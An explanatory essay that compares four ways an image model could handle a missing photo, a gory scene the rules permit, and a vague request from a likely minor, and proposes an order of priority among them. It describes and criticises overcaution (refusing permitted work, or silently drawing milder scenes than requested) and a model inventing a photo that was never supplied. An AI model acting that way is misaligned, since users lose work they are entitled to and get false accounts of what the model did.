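| Absent photo | Invent a likely photo | Report that it is missing | Invent a pleasant photo | No objection to inventing one |
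| Blank photo | Return it or invent a photo | Report that it is blank | Return it | No objection to either |
| Absent photo that the user calls graphic | Invent a graphic photo | Report that it is missing | Invent a pleasant photo | Refuse |
| Explicit request for a gory scene that the rules permit | Draw it | Draw it | Draw a milder scene | Refuse |
| Vague request from a likely minor | Draw what an adult would get | Ask, or draw something suitable for a teenager | Draw something mild | Refuse if a graphic result is likely |

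When a user says **"Draw anything,"** all four positions agree that the model should draw without asking a question, because the user has said that any picture will do. They differ only over the rare graphic result. Under the tool view, a graphic picture is one of the things the model might draw. The harmless-picture view is slightly better here, because the user has no reason to prefer a graphic picture to a lighthouse and loses nothing if the system discards it and draws again.

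**A missing photo.** Only the colleague view gives the right answer when applied literally. A better version of the tool view would give the same answer, because ordinary tools also need something to work on. A scanner with no page in it reports an error, and a photo editor with no file open can't adjust the contrast. The refusal view fails because its rule is based on the likely result. A request to restore an old photo is unlikely to produce anything graphic, so the rule would allow it, even though it would occasionally produce a horrible picture.

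When a user asks a model to restore a photo and the file is blank, it is more useful to say so than to return the white rectangle, as Gemini did for Android Authority. Returning it is faithful to the file and upsets nobody, but the user may think the restoration failed and try again with the same file. The model also has to read the instruction, because a user may upload a blank file on purpose, for example to have a cat drawn on it.

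The four positions give different answers when the user describes a missing photo as graphic. The tool view leads to the picture that the "working as designed" argument defends. Under the harmless-picture view, someone who described a photo of an injury gets a smiling stranger. A refusal avoids both results but gives the user the wrong reason. If the missing photo shows the user's great-grandfather in a field hospital, the rules might well allow the system to restore it, but a user who is told only that the content is forbidden may never attach it. The colleague view again works best, and it doesn't require the model to comment on the photo's contents.

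**A gory scene that the rules permit.** An illustrator asks for a picture of a surgeon amputating a leg in 1916, with visible blood, for a history book. Under both the tool view and the colleague view, the model should draw it. A colleague might ask how much detail the publisher will accept, but wouldn't ask whether the illustrator really wants the picture. The argument for protecting unwarned viewers doesn't apply, because the illustrator expects the blood. Readers of the book may not expect it, but the publisher can decide what to print.

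Supporters of the other two views can reach the same answer by narrowing them. The harmless-picture view could apply only to details the user left open, and the refusal view only to pictures that would break the rules. Both changes improve the views and remove most of the disagreement about this case.

**A vague request from a likely minor.** Suppose a user who seems to be about 14 asks for "something scary". The tool view is the worst approach here, because a model following it would ignore who is asking. The model doesn't need to refuse, since it can draw something scary that isn't graphic, such as a haunted house. The harmless-picture view works well as long as the picture is still scary. A kitten, for example, would be harmless but wouldn't be what the user asked for.

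OpenAI takes a similar approach. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a more protected version of ChatGPT for users under 18, with less graphic content. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds that teenagers should get safer alternatives when a conversation becomes riskier. If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the under-18 version and lets adults verify their age.

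Some adults will get the teenage version by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognizes 90 of them but also mistakes 90 of the 900 adults for minors. Half of the 180 people who get the teenage version are then adults. This hardly matters for a vague request, since an adult who gets a haunted house can ask for something stronger. It matters more to the illustrator, who would have to prove their age before getting the amputation scene.

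### Which view should take priority

Each position gives a good answer to some of these requests and a bad one to others, so the order in which a system applies them matters. One order that handles all six cases is:

1. Check that every picture the request depends on has arrived and isn't blank. If one is missing, say so and stop.
2. Draw what the user specified, if the rules allow it for that user.
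3. Where the request leaves open how graphic the picture should be, choose a milder option that still answers it.
4. Refuse only if no permitted picture would answer the request, and say that this is the reason.

If the model considered refusing first, it would cite content rules to the user with the field hospital photo instead of telling them the file was missing. The illustrator would get a picture of a clean bandage instead of an amputation if the model tried a milder version before following the user's own words.

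The third step is the most open to objection, because people who like horror would have to ask for blood, while people who dislike it would get what they want automatically. But a user who finds a picture too mild can add a few words and try again, and rewording the request doesn't help a user who has already seen a picture they find too graphic.
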